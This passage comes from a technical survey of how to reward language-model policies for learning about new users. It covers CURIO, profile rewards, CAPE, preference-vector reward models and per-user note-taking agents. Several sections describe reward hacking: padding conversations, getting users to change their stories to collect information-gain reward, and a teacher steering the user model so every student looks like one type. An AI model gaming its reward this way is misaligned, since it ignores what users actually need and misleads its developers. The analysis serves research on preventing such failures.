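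Discounting adds a smaller distortion. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a final belief of 0.8, the leftover log-accuracy term is −0.16 after three turns but −0.12 after six, so the policy earns slightly more reward by taking longer. The accuracy version slightly favours finishing sooner, because its potential is positive and delay shrinks it.

The uncorrected version may be better for reducing memorisation, though. A policy that has memorised every training user already earns full reward on those users, so it is among the best policies for them. The corrected version doesn't change which policies are best, so this policy remains among them. A policy that asks for Khloe's name and remembers her strategy would then earn the same reward as one that asks about her personality. Under the uncorrected version, the policy that asks about her personality earns up to $0.656\lambda$ more, because the user model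 learns nothing from the name.

The corrected version could still help by affecting what the policy learns first. A useful question would earn a reward from the start of training, whereas a name becomes useful only after the policy has trained on the same user many times. But once the policy could do equally well by asking or by recognising the name, the reward would not favour asking.

### Results in the two tasks

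Policies with the added rewards chose the correct strategy for new users in 82.0% to 87.5% of conversations, depending on the version, compared with 68.5% for the baseline. With 200 conversations per policy, the smallest improvement over the baseline was 13.5 points, plus or minus about 8 points.

The order among the versions is much less certain. The 5.5-point difference between 82.0% and 87.5% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and another training run could easily change the order.

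The best result is also close to the 90% that a policy can reach without asking about motivation, and none of these policies learned to ask about it.

In the teaching task, Wan and colleagues found that every version based on accuracy improved personalisation. The log-accuracy version, which won 76% of the personalisation comparisons against the baseline, also did best on conversation quality. Distinguishing its 54% win rate on quality from an even split would take about 600 comparisons, so the result is better evidence that quality didn't suffer than that it improved.

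Other versions did reduce quality somewhat, though the potential-based ones reduced it less. A developer who looked only at personalisation would have picked the policy with the 92% win rate, which taught almost nothing about photosynthesis.

### Padded conversations and steered students

Rewarding a policy for the user model's current belief, rather than for improvement in that belief, encourages the policy to prolong the conversation. Suppose the reward at the end of each turn equals the user model's belief in the correct user type. Once Khloe has revealed her personality, every further turn earns 0.80, even if the policy only chats about the weather. The policy earns a total of 1.31 over three turns, and padding the conversation to six turns raises the total to 3.71. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) lists repetitive questions and attempts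 to retain the user among the known ways personalised dialogue agents exploit their rewards.

Rewards for improvement can also have loopholes. Information gain is positive whenever the belief about the user changes, so a policy can earn it by getting a user to change their story. If there are two user types and the belief in one of them rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the policy earns 0.19. If the belief then falls back to 0.5 and rises to 0.8 again, the total is 0.61, even though the final belief is the same as after the first rise.

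Clipping creates a similar incentive. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards increases in the model's belief in the correct answer and ignores decreases, so that the model isn't penalised for temporarily losing confidence. The method improved results at every model size tested. In the example with two types, however, an accuracy reward clipped in this way would be 0.6 for the detour and 0.3 for the direct route. The method also includes an efficiency term, which could weaken the incentive to take such detours.

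Some developers limit how much of this reward a policy can receive. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a clipped entropy reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and in its simulator gives it only during the first two turns. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) caps the reward for any one question and penalises longer conversations. It also estimates what each question makes possible later, since a question that reveals little by itself can lead to a useful one.

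Entropy rewards led to a more worrying failure in the teaching task, where the policies did very well with one kind of student and badly with the other. The teacher insisted on hands-on activities even after a student said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the policy leading the user model to classify every student as the same type.

A teacher rewarded for reducing the user model's entropy can score higher by steering the user model than by learning what the student likes. In a simple example, half the students like stories and half like hands-on activities, so the entropy starts at 0.69. If a teacher asks an honest question and the user model then assigns 80% probability to the correct type, the entropy falls to 0.50 and the teacher's reward is 0.19. If another teacher talks about hands-on activities until the user model assigns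 95% probability to the hands-on type, the entropy falls to 0.20 and the reward is 0.49, even if the student prefers stories.

Under the accuracy version, the second teacher would gain 0.45 with hands-on students and lose 0.45 with other students, for an average of zero. The honest teacher would gain 0.30 with both. Using the student's true type therefore removes the benefit of steering everyone the same way.

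A zero final potential would also have removed the overall benefit, because a later penalty would have cancelled any reward the teacher received for the user model's certainty. Even then, a policy that weighted early rewards more heavily than the later penalty might have learned the habit for a while.

### What the user model already knew

The most serious objection to the exercise result is that the user model contained knowledge the baseline lacked. Its designers had specified which five of the 20 attributes mattered and how they determined the strategy. The added reward passed some of this knowledge to the policy by marking a question about personality as useful and a question about names as useless. On this view, the policy learned to ask good questions because the reward drew on the designers' knowledge of which attributes mattered.

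The accuracy versions also use the right strategy for each training user. The baseline's script uses the same information to grade the final recommendation, so CURIO's only advantage here is using it sooner and more often. However, the baseline receives nothing like the list of relevant attributes.

The entropy version reached 84.0% even though its added reward did not depend on which strategy was correct. This is within sampling error of the best accuracy version, so giving the user model the answer may have made little difference in this task. But the result answers only half of the objection, because the entropy version still used the five attributes and the script still rewarded correct recommendations at the end.

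That final reward may also explain why entropy worked here and failed in the teaching task. A health adviser that led the user model to infer the wrong type would tend to recommend the wrong strategy and lose the reward of 3.0. The teaching reward model did not score whether a lesson suited the student, so the teacher lost little reward by steering the student.

A fairer baseline would have the list of five attributes in its instructions but no added reward. If it did about as well as CURIO, the list would explain most of CURIO's advantage. If it still did much worse, the reward after each turn would have to be contributing something beyond the list.

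The objection matters most in areas where nobody has such a list. If a developer left medication out of a health adviser's user model, the policy would get no extra reward for asking about it. In a six-turn conversation, the policy might then ask only the listed questions and never ask about medication.

*InfoPO* (2026) describes a reward that doesn't need a separate user model. It compares how probable the policy's next words are with the user's reply visible and with it hidden, so the policy is rewarded for questions whose answers change what it does next. The developer doesn't have to specify which facts matter, but a policy that had memorised names could earn this reward by asking for the user's name, because the answer "Khloe" would change its recommendation. CURIO's judge is a separate user model, which doesn't share what the policy has memorised about its training users.

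### Rewarding an accurate profile

Three other methods make learning about the user an explicit goal. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for writing an accurate profile of the user. *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, PersonalAgent, to detect when its profile lacks information it needs. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* replaces the trained questioning policy with a statistical model called CAPE.

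All of them report results under arguably unseen conditions, but what is new differs from test to test. The measures also differ, so readers can compare scores only within a row.

| Method | What is new in the test | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIO | People | 82.0–87.5% | 68.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Profile reward | Profile contents, in a familiar format | 73.4 | 45.3 for training on fixed preference pairs |
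| Profile reward | Kinds of attribute as well as their values | 52.7 | 27.3 for training on fixed preference pairs |
| PersonalAgent | A preference missing from the conversation | 68.4% | 34.7% for the untrained model |
| CAPE | Problems | 77–87% | 55–76% for ordinary reinforcement learning |

Zhao and colleagues call their framework RLPA, short for Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment. After each turn, a policy with 3 billion parameters writes both a reply and its current profile of the user, as a list of attributes and values. The reward for the profile is its F1 score, a standard measure that penalises both omissions and mistakes:

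$$R_t^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat P_t \cap P|}{|\hat P_t| + |P|}$$

Here $P$ is the user's true profile, $\hat P_t$ is the policy's estimate of it, and the vertical bars count entries. If the user has ten attributes and the policy lists four, three of them correctly, the score is $6/14$, or 0.43. The policy earns a second reward only if GPT-4o-mini judges that the reply suits the profile and is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative.

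Unlike CURIO's user model in the exercise task, the F1 score treats all attributes as equally important. A hobby counts as much as a health problem, whatever the user needs help with. The developer doesn't have to decide which facts matter, but the policy can't learn from the profile reward to prefer relevant questions. The simulated users also make questions less necessary, because they are instructed to reveal their profiles gradually.

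The policy's average score was 45.5 with only the profile reward, 66.2 with only the reward for suitable replies, and 73.4 with both. The policy trained with only the profile reward could describe its users but struggled to use the description. The 7-point improvement from adding the profile reward is fairly uncertain. The full method's turn-by-turn scores are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests 74 test users, and a single score from a group that small has a standard error of about 5 points.

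The drop from 73.4 to 52.7 when the attributes were unfamiliar is probably mostly due to the second test being harder in general, rather than to a failure to generalise. GPT-4o, which had no training in either profile format, fell from 74.6 to 54.7 on the same two tests, so neither score by itself measures a generalisation gap.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the user's preferences in the middle of a conversation. RLPA's score dipped to 70.3 on the turn when the preferences changed and rose to 82.4 three turns later. The score of a model trained on fixed preference pairs fell from 71.6 to 25.7 and recovered little. This is good evidence that RLPA responds to what the user is saying now, rather than recognising the user and replaying a stored strategy.

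### What "unseen" means in ALOE-Unseen

RLPA's tests use ALOE, a collection of conversations with invented people whose profiles are known. Zhang and colleagues built ALOE-Unseen from it to test whether a model can tell that it doesn't know enough and needs to ask. Each of the 3,820 conversations reveals some of a person's preferences, then ends with a request that depends on one they haven't mentioned. The person might ask for a restaurant without having mentioned an allergy.

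PersonalAgent has 4 billion parameters and updates a profile of the user after each turn of a conversation. In training, another language model grades each update, and PersonalAgent receives full reward only if the update is complete, informative, consistent and free of invented facts. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on explanations of which preference was missing. It scored 68.4% on ALOE-Unseen, compared with 54.2% for the best competing method, a general-purpose agent called ReAct.

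The choice of reward made a large difference. Replacing the judge with an F1 score like RLPA's lowered the result to 53.6%, and replacing it with a word-overlap measure lowered it to 36.5%. Part of the judge's advantage may come from the test, which GPT-4.1 graded on several of the criteria the judge used.

The name ALOE-Unseen can mislead because the unseen part is a preference, not a person. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of the conversations to training and 10% to testing. ALOE-Unseen has more conversations than ALOE's 3,310 invented people, so some people must appear more than once. Unless the researchers kept each person's conversations together, some people probably appear in both the training and test sets. The improvement from 34.7% to 68.4% shows that a model can learn to notice missing information, but not how well that skill carries over to new people.

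A policy also has to do more than recognise that it lacks information about the user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* cites an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences produced replies that suited the user less than a generic answer.

### Planning questions without training a questioner

CAPE, short for Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation, separates two things that reinforcement learning has to learn together: how people's preferences relate to one another, and what to ask next. It learns the first from complete profiles, before any conversation takes place. People who want formal definitions may, for example, also tend to want a structured format. CAPE captures such patterns with linear regression:

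$$v_c = \beta_c^{\top} z + \epsilon$$

The value $v_c$ is the user's preference on one criterion, $z$ is a list of the answers so far, $\beta_c$ holds the learned weights and $\epsilon$ is random error. The whole system has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

With a new user, CAPE picks either the question with the most informative expected answer or the one with the most uncertain answer. It then uses the user's response to update its predictions for all the other criteria. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply. In one example, two users give opposite answers when asked whether they like a conversational tone. CAPE then asks the first about humour and the second about formal definitions. The trained policy asks both users about academic citations, on which neither has a preference.

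When two users gave different answers, CAPE changed its next question in 39–62% of cases across the four areas, compared with 0–28% for the trained policy. Yet when CAPE asked its questions at random, its replies scored only about 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale. Choosing the questions saved roughly one question per user. Most of the benefit came from inferring the preferences that CAPE hadn't asked about.

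Question choice should matter more in the exercise task, where the deciding attributes are poor predictors of one another. Knowing that Khloe has no injury barely helps the policy predict whether she is an extrovert. With six turns and 20 possible topics, the policy can't do well by picking topics at random.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* explains the trained policy's weaker results by the number of possibilities it has to explore. With 20 criteria and five questions, there are

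$$20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16 = 1{,}860{,}480$$

possible sequences, and the policy receives one score for each whole attempt. CAPE's training data contain a separate label for every preference. This is a fair account of why the final reward is such a weak signal, but a policy doesn't need to try every sequence to improve. The exercise baseline gained 14.5 points with new users from a reward that came only at the end.

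CAPE's advantage also depends on having complete profiles. Both systems trained on simulated users with known preferences, but a developer would have to ask each real user about every criterion. The researchers held out test problems but did not split the data by person, so the 77–87% range shows performance on new problems, not necessarily on new users.

A comparison that combines CAPE and CURIO is still missing. The researchers suggest keeping CAPE's belief model fixed and training a policy to ask questions, rewarding it for the information it gains at each turn. If that policy did no better than CAPE's simple rule for choosing questions, reinforcement learning would have added little beyond a good belief model.

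CAPE's input contains no names or life stories, so it can't use them to recognise anyone. It can still rely on proxies, because it treats one stated preference as evidence about others. If people who want technical detail usually also want worked examples, CAPE will predict that a new user who wants detail wants examples too, perhaps without asking. This can mislead it in the same way as hobbies in the library example.

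## Describing a new user in terms learned from others

CAPE can serve new users because it describes every user by their answers to the same questions. A system that stores a separate description under each user's ID has none for someone new. Researchers have built personalised reward models and assistants of both kinds, and the choice between them largely determines what a new user gets.

### One vector per user ID

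Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, gave each training user a vector, a list of numbers that summarises their preferences. Their method, P-RLHF, learns the vector from the user's comparisons and puts it in front of every prompt, so that the assistant's replies depend on it. The vector for user $i$ is

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where $e_0$ is the same for everyone and $o_i$ is that user's own offset. Training uses each comparison twice, once with the user's own vector and once with $e_0$ alone, so the assistant also learns to reply to someone it can't identify. A new user has no offset and gets $e_0$.

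Li and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with ten simulated annotators. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained assistant gave those three empty summaries, the shortest possible. With the generic vector, it wrote long summaries, much like an ordinarily trained assistant, so a new annotator who liked short summaries would have got long ones.

A user ID identifies a user just as Khloe's name does, but P-RLHF fails more safely than a policy that has memorised names. When P-RLHF finds no entry for an ID, it falls back on the average preference, whereas the policy might give a new user named Khloe the exercise plan it learned for an earlier one.

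One variant of P-RLHF builds each user's vector as a weighted mix of 10 or 100 shared vectors. It learns the weights separately for each user ID and has no procedure for working out a new user's weights, so it can't describe a new user in terms of the shared vectors. New users can instead supply a written self-description, which the assistant reads as text.

On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, the version with 100 shared vectors did at least as well as ordinary training in 65.8% of comparisons (ties count as wins for both sides). The 76 test samples came from ten training users and ten new ones, and the published figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the new users benefited.

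### Inferring a hidden vector from a few choices

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting new choices by people in the training data from predicting the choices of anyone in the population. P-RLHF's offsets help only with users in the training data. To help a new user, a system has to compute a description of them from something they can supply, and most methods use comparisons.

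*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set, and the system uses the first to predict the second.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses two networks for this. An encoder reads a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$. A decoder then scores replies for a user with that $z$. As *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a later refinement, writes it, the probability that the user prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

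$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big), \qquad z \sim q(z \mid D_h)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons by user $h$ and $q$ is the encoder. Training adjusts both networks until the sampled vectors make each user's recorded choices probable. Neither network receives an ID. A new user makes a few comparisons, the encoder runs once, and nobody has to retrain anything.

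The distribution over $z$ serves the same purpose as the belief over user types in the exercise task, except that it covers a continuous space instead of a list. The method uses this distribution to pick informative comparisons, so it needs fewer of them. The 2026 refinement also reduces $z$'s influence on the score when the evidence about a user is weak.

Comparisons measure only the difference between two scores, so the learned rewards can be on very different scales for different users. Variational preference learning bounds the scores because differing scales make it harder to train one policy for all users.

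An encoder can still memorise training users. If a user's reference comparisons are always the same, they could identify the user as a name would, and the decoder could reproduce the user's other choices from memory. The prescription system in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* fails in the same way when it identifies individual patients. Drawing a different reference set each time should make this harder, but only a test with new people can show whether it works. According to Barreto and colleagues, the 2024 work tested only new choices by training users.

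### Weighted sums of shared features

A simpler design assumes that everyone judges replies by the same features but gives them different weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_j w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

A network $\phi$ scores each reply on several features, and the weights $w_u$ represent how much user $u$ cares about each. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto and colleagues proposed the same architecture at about the same time. During training, the system learns the features and all the training users' weights together. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights.

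Suppose each reply is scored on two features, how detailed and how encouraging it is. A new user compares four pairs of replies. Each difference in the table is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's.

| Comparison | Difference in detail | Difference in encouragement | Fitted probability of this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0.57 |
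| 4 | +1 | +1 | 0.77 |

Write $d_i$ for the pair of differences in comparison $i$. The system looks for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sigma(w \cdot d_i) - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part rewards weights that make the user's choices probable, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta w = \sum_i (1-p_i)\,d_i, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot d_i)$$

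With $\beta = 1$, the solution gives weights of 0.88 for detail and 0.30 for encouragement. Readers can use the last column to check that the detail weight is $0.29 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.88$ and the encouragement weight is $-0.36 + 0.43 + 0.23 = 0.30$. This user seems to care about three times as much about detail as about encouragement. If one reply is two units more detailed than another but one unit less encouraging, the model predicts an 81% chance that the user will choose the more detailed one.

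Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit. Weights of 2 and 1 get all four choices right, weights of 4 and 2 do so with more confidence, and larger weights in the same ratio increase the confidence further. Four consistent answers are not enough to justify that much confidence, and the penalty keeps the weights small until there are more answers.

PReF also selects each new comparison to test the combination of features whose weight is least certain. If all four replies had differed only in detail, it would next offer two that differ in encouragement. With this method, 10 to 20 answers are enough to fit a new user's weights. In a test with people, GPT-4o replies that PReF had fitted to each person won 67% of comparisons against the model's default replies.

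Fitting a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best answer. Learning the features is much less stable, because the features and the training users' weights are both unknown and depend on each other. The solution also isn't unique, since mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. A learned feature therefore may not correspond to a recognisable quality such as "detail".

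Barreto and colleagues tested their model on 500 simulated users held out of training. Each user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the model predicted a new user's choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Real people probably have more familiar combinations of tastes than liking long replies with few adverbs, so language models may do better with them.

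A more informative comparison used features from an ordinary reward model, trained without any record of who made each choice. Fitting weights on these features was no better than not adapting to the user at all. Training on pooled choices evidently discards the features on which people differ, and ten answers from a new user can't restore them.

A model that describes users with shared features can still memorise individuals. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features or parameters may effectively become a separate reward model for each rater. Ten yes-or-no entries are enough to give each of 800 users a different code, so even a short vector can identify a user, not just describe them. Developers have to restrict the model enough that raters share features.

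### More raters or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a reward model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance across the whole population. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|L - \hat L| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

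Here $L$ is the average prediction error across the population and $\hat L$ is the average on the training data, both on a scale from 0 to 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the error varies among one rater's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average error varies between raters.

Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, so more comparisons from the same raters can't reduce the part of the bound that comes from differences between people. With illustrative values of 0.04 for $V_{\text{within}}$, 0.01 for $V_{\text{between}}$ and 5% for $\delta$, the bound is as follows.

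| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 10,000 comparisons. Spreading them over more people reduces the bound by a factor of seven, whereas unlimited extra answers from the original 100 hardly change it. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of raters $m$ grows.

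A personalised model needs more than one comparison from at least some raters. Otherwise, the data contain no information about which preferences occur together in the same person, and recording who answered is pointless. The bound applies to a model fixed in advance. For a model chosen by training, Barreto and colleagues prove a looser bound that grows slowly with the variety of models training can choose from.

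The bound applies to predictions of preferences, so it doesn't cover the exercise policy. But that policy's training resembles the second row, because the same users appear in it repeatedly.

### Personas and similar users

A text description of a user is easier to inspect than a learned vector, and it can be used with models other than the one that produced it. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that reads three of a user's past choices, writes a short persona and a weighted scoring guide for the current request, and scores replies by that guide. For one user's question about moral responsibility, the guide gave philosophical engagement 15 points out of 100, but the same user's guide for a music recommendation did not include it.

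All users share the same reward model, and its weights don't change for a new user. The model learned first from examples by OpenAI's o3, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for preferring the reply the user chose and for covering the user's stated criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped their users' personas into 50 clusters, which they call prototypes. The system assigns a new user to the nearest prototype, finds the most similar users in it and also scores replies by those users' preferences. The final score is the average from the new user's own guides plus the average from the similar users.

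On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the preferred reply 72.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% for an ordinary reward model that ignored the user. Using sixteen guides for the user plus eight from similar users raised accuracy to 75.9%. But using 32 guides for the user alone gave 75.6%, so most of that improvement came from repeated sampling. Using only the eight guides from similar users gave 66.9%, slightly below the reward model that ignored the user.

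The test of generalisation to new users is weaker than it looks. The reward model took as input three past questions from people on a different site and ranked six language models by how well they answered those people's later questions. Its ranking correlated with a reference ranking by other models at 0.638 on average, against 0.619 for a general-purpose model about 30 times its size. With only six models to rank, the correlation in each subject area can change only in steps of 0.057, so the difference of 0.019 between the averages amounts to one step in one of the three areas. The test also ranks the models over all users together, so a reward model could score well without predicting any one person's preferences.

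### A profile that other models can read

In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model, AlignXplore+, to summarise a user's history in a form that any other language model can use. The history can be clicks, purchases or choices between replies. As more history arrives, the model updates the summary without rereading everything.

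To create training examples, Liu and colleagues had a language model write summaries that would help explain a particular later choice by the user. The model saw the options but not which one the user had picked, so it couldn't copy the answer into the summary. They discarded any summary from which a second model failed to predict the choice, then merged the rest. Next they used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the probability that a separate model, given the summary, assigned to the user's actual choice. They also rewarded summaries that were good starting points for later updates.

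AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 72.1% for the same 8-billion-parameter model before training and 73.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Several of these benchmarks came from services that had supplied no training data. The summaries remained useful when given to other models.

Compressing a user's history reduces accuracy. On film recommendations, a model given the full history chose correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for one given only AlignXplore+'s summary.

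Transfer between services depended on the direction. Summaries of people's preferences in dialogue predicted their choice between two news articles 74.9% of the time, but summaries of news clicks predicted preferred replies only 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. A click on an article about football gives little evidence of how someone wants advice phrased. Liu and colleagues had to construct these cross-service users from existing datasets, so the test only simulates a person moving from one service to another.

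### Choosing a style from the conversation

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four response styles (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough) as adapters, small sets of extra weights on a shared model. Their system uses a separate classifier, the router, to pick a style or a combination such as warm and concise from the current request, without keeping a description of the user.

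A critic explained what to change in each adapter's own replies. An unmodified copy of the model, given the critique, then computed how likely each next word should be. Training moved the adapter towards those probabilities but skipped any reply the critic had accepted. The method fits nothing to individual users, so it treats new users the same way as training users.

Shen and colleagues tested the adapters on 500 requests from users outside the training set. A model judge preferred the adapters' replies in 61.7% of comparisons with a model given written style instructions by the same router. However, the requests had been reworded to state the desired style, as in "Keep it friendly and short, please!", so the test measures how well the system follows a stated preference, not whether it can infer an unstated one.

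A second experiment comes closer to inference. It uses openings from Education Dialogue, the task in which Wan and colleagues' baseline converged on one lesson for every student. The tutor has two adapters, one for explaining directly and one for guiding with questions, and the router chooses between them after each student reply. When students changed their preference in the middle of a lesson, 76.7% of their replies contained no complaint, compared with 79.2% when the tutor knew about the change in advance. The router switches only after the student objects, so the tutor always gets at least one turn wrong. The simulated students also objected plainly, which real students may not do.

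### A notebook for each user

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, an agent that keeps a separate set of text notes for each user, initially empty. Before each task, PAHF looks for a relevant note. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and it revises the notes. The underlying language model, GPT-4o, gets no extra training.

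Here the agent can legitimately use a user ID to retrieve what that person has said before, but it doesn't treat the ID as evidence of what they might want. It has no record of a new user, so it asks what they want.

Liang and colleagues tested the agent with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated shoppers. They first let it learn each user's preferences, then changed the preferences and let it learn again. The table gives success rates on new tasks after each round of learning, when the agent could no longer ask or receive corrections.

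| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, an agent that kept notes but could only ask questions did worse than one without notes once preferences had changed. Its notes recorded preferences as certain, so nothing seemed ambiguous and it stopped asking. A note that a user likes Coke is harmful once they have switched to Sprite, and only a correction can reveal the switch.

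Liang and colleagues express this as a bound on the expected number of mistakes over $T$ tasks:

$$O\big(K + \gamma\,T\,m^{-k}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of times the user's preferences change, $\gamma$ is the share of ambiguous tasks, and the agent asks up to $k$ questions, each with $m$ equally informative answers. Each change in preferences leads to about one mistake, which the user then corrects. On ambiguous tasks, each question divides the chance of a mistake by $m$, so two questions with three possible answers each leave about a ninth of the original mistakes. The result assumes that every question is well chosen and that one correction is enough.

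### Independent comparisons

The developers of these methods chose their own tests. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, including variational preference learning and a reward-model version of P-RLHF, on the same three datasets. The methods' accuracy differed by as much as 36% when users disagreed strongly, but nearly all of them performed about equally well when users mostly agreed, as the annotators of Reddit summaries did.

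P-RLHF was the most accurate method for users in the training data. It beat training a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%, because it could also learn from other people's choices. But it only partly captured the preferences of a user who regularly disagreed with the majority, and the separate reward models captured them better.

P-RLHF has no way to adapt to new users, so Dong and colleagues tested other methods with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. Group Preference Optimization did best. It trains a small network on many users to predict a person's choices from examples of their earlier ones, and it performed almost as well as a reward model trained on all 100,000 of that user's comparisons. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar training user was barely better than using one model for everyone. P-GenRM's results also showed that similar users were a poor substitute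 for a person's own choices.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found that both Group Preference Optimization (57.9%) and variational preference learning (58.1%) were less accurate than an ordinary reward model (67.2%) on Chatbot Arena. Differences between the users probably explain much of the disagreement with Dong and colleagues' results. Dong and colleagues simulated new users with reward models, whose preferences are always consistent, while the Chatbot Arena choices came from real people, whose preferences are not.

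Personalisation can also weaken a reward model's existing abilities. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model that had been trained for safety and sound reasoning on a single user's preferences, and its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. They tested only models fine-tuned separately for each user, so the figure may not apply to methods that fit a few weights on fixed features. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards such as safety. A developer could then keep the weights of those features the same for everyone.

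### What a new user has to provide

The designs differ in how much they need from a new person before they can help.

| Method | Needed from a new person | Learned once for everyone | Worked out for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | Optional self-description | Assistant and generic vector | A vector, for training users only |
| Variational preference learning | A few comparisons | Encoder and decoder | A distribution over hidden vectors |
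| PReF and reward features | About 10–30 comparisons | Features | Weights |
| P-GenRM | Three past choices | Reward model and 50 prototypes | Persona and scoring guide |
| AlignXplore+ | A history of choices | Model that writes summaries | Text summary |
| Persona learning from feedback | The current conversation | Adapters and router | Nothing |
| PAHF | Answers and corrections | General-purpose language model | Text notes |

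A reward model personalised with too little history can be less accurate than one that ignores the user. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM was right 59.8% of the time with one past choice per user and 64.6% with two, compared with 67.2% for the reward model that ignored the user. P-GenRM overtook that model only with the third choice, and a fourth brought no further improvement. A developer could use the unpersonalised model until a user has made three choices.

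The conversations in the exercise task are too short for ten comparisons, so the policy has to learn about the user by asking questions. Comparisons also show what people like, which isn't always what they need. Someone with a bad knee may prefer the reply that recommends running, and weights fitted to their choices wouldn't reliably reveal the injury.

With text profiles, a policy can again memorise users by details such as names and hobbies. Suppose a profile describes Khloe as an uninjured extrovert who prefers to be indoors. Many training users fit that description, so what a policy learns from them can help a new user who also fits it. If the profile instead lists baking and a cat, a policy trained repeatedly on the same 800 profiles can memorise Khloe from the profile as easily as from the conversation.

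The profile writer's training affects which details it includes. AlignXplore+ earned its reward when a separate model could predict the user's choice from the summary. That model had no record of Khloe's earlier choices, so mentioning her name should earn no reward. Mentioning baking could still earn one if people who bake tend to make similar choices. The reward therefore discourages identifiers but not proxies, and a proxy can mislead every model that uses the profile.

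Profiles can also overgeneralise, as some of the extracted facts in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* did. Because profiles are text, people can read and correct their own. Developers can also apply the swap tests to the profiles.

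## Training on more varied users and supervising the choice of strategy

A policy can memorise Khloe only if she appears repeatedly in its training. Developers can therefore vary the training users' irrelevant details or add users who behave differently. They can also reward the model for choosing a suitable strategy, or keep its weights fixed and optimise the code around it.

### A new name for every conversation

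Suppose the training program gave each simulated user a random name at the start of every conversation. Khloe would still be an extrovert who prefers to be indoors, but she might be Priya in one conversation and Tom in the next. With a list of 1,000 names and 480,000 conversations, each name would come up about 480 times and belong to about 360 different users. The name would then say almost nothing about the right strategy:

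$$P(\text{strategy} \mid \text{name}) \approx P(\text{strategy})$$

A policy that relied on the name alone would do no better than one that had no information about its users, so asking for a name would waste a turn even with training users.

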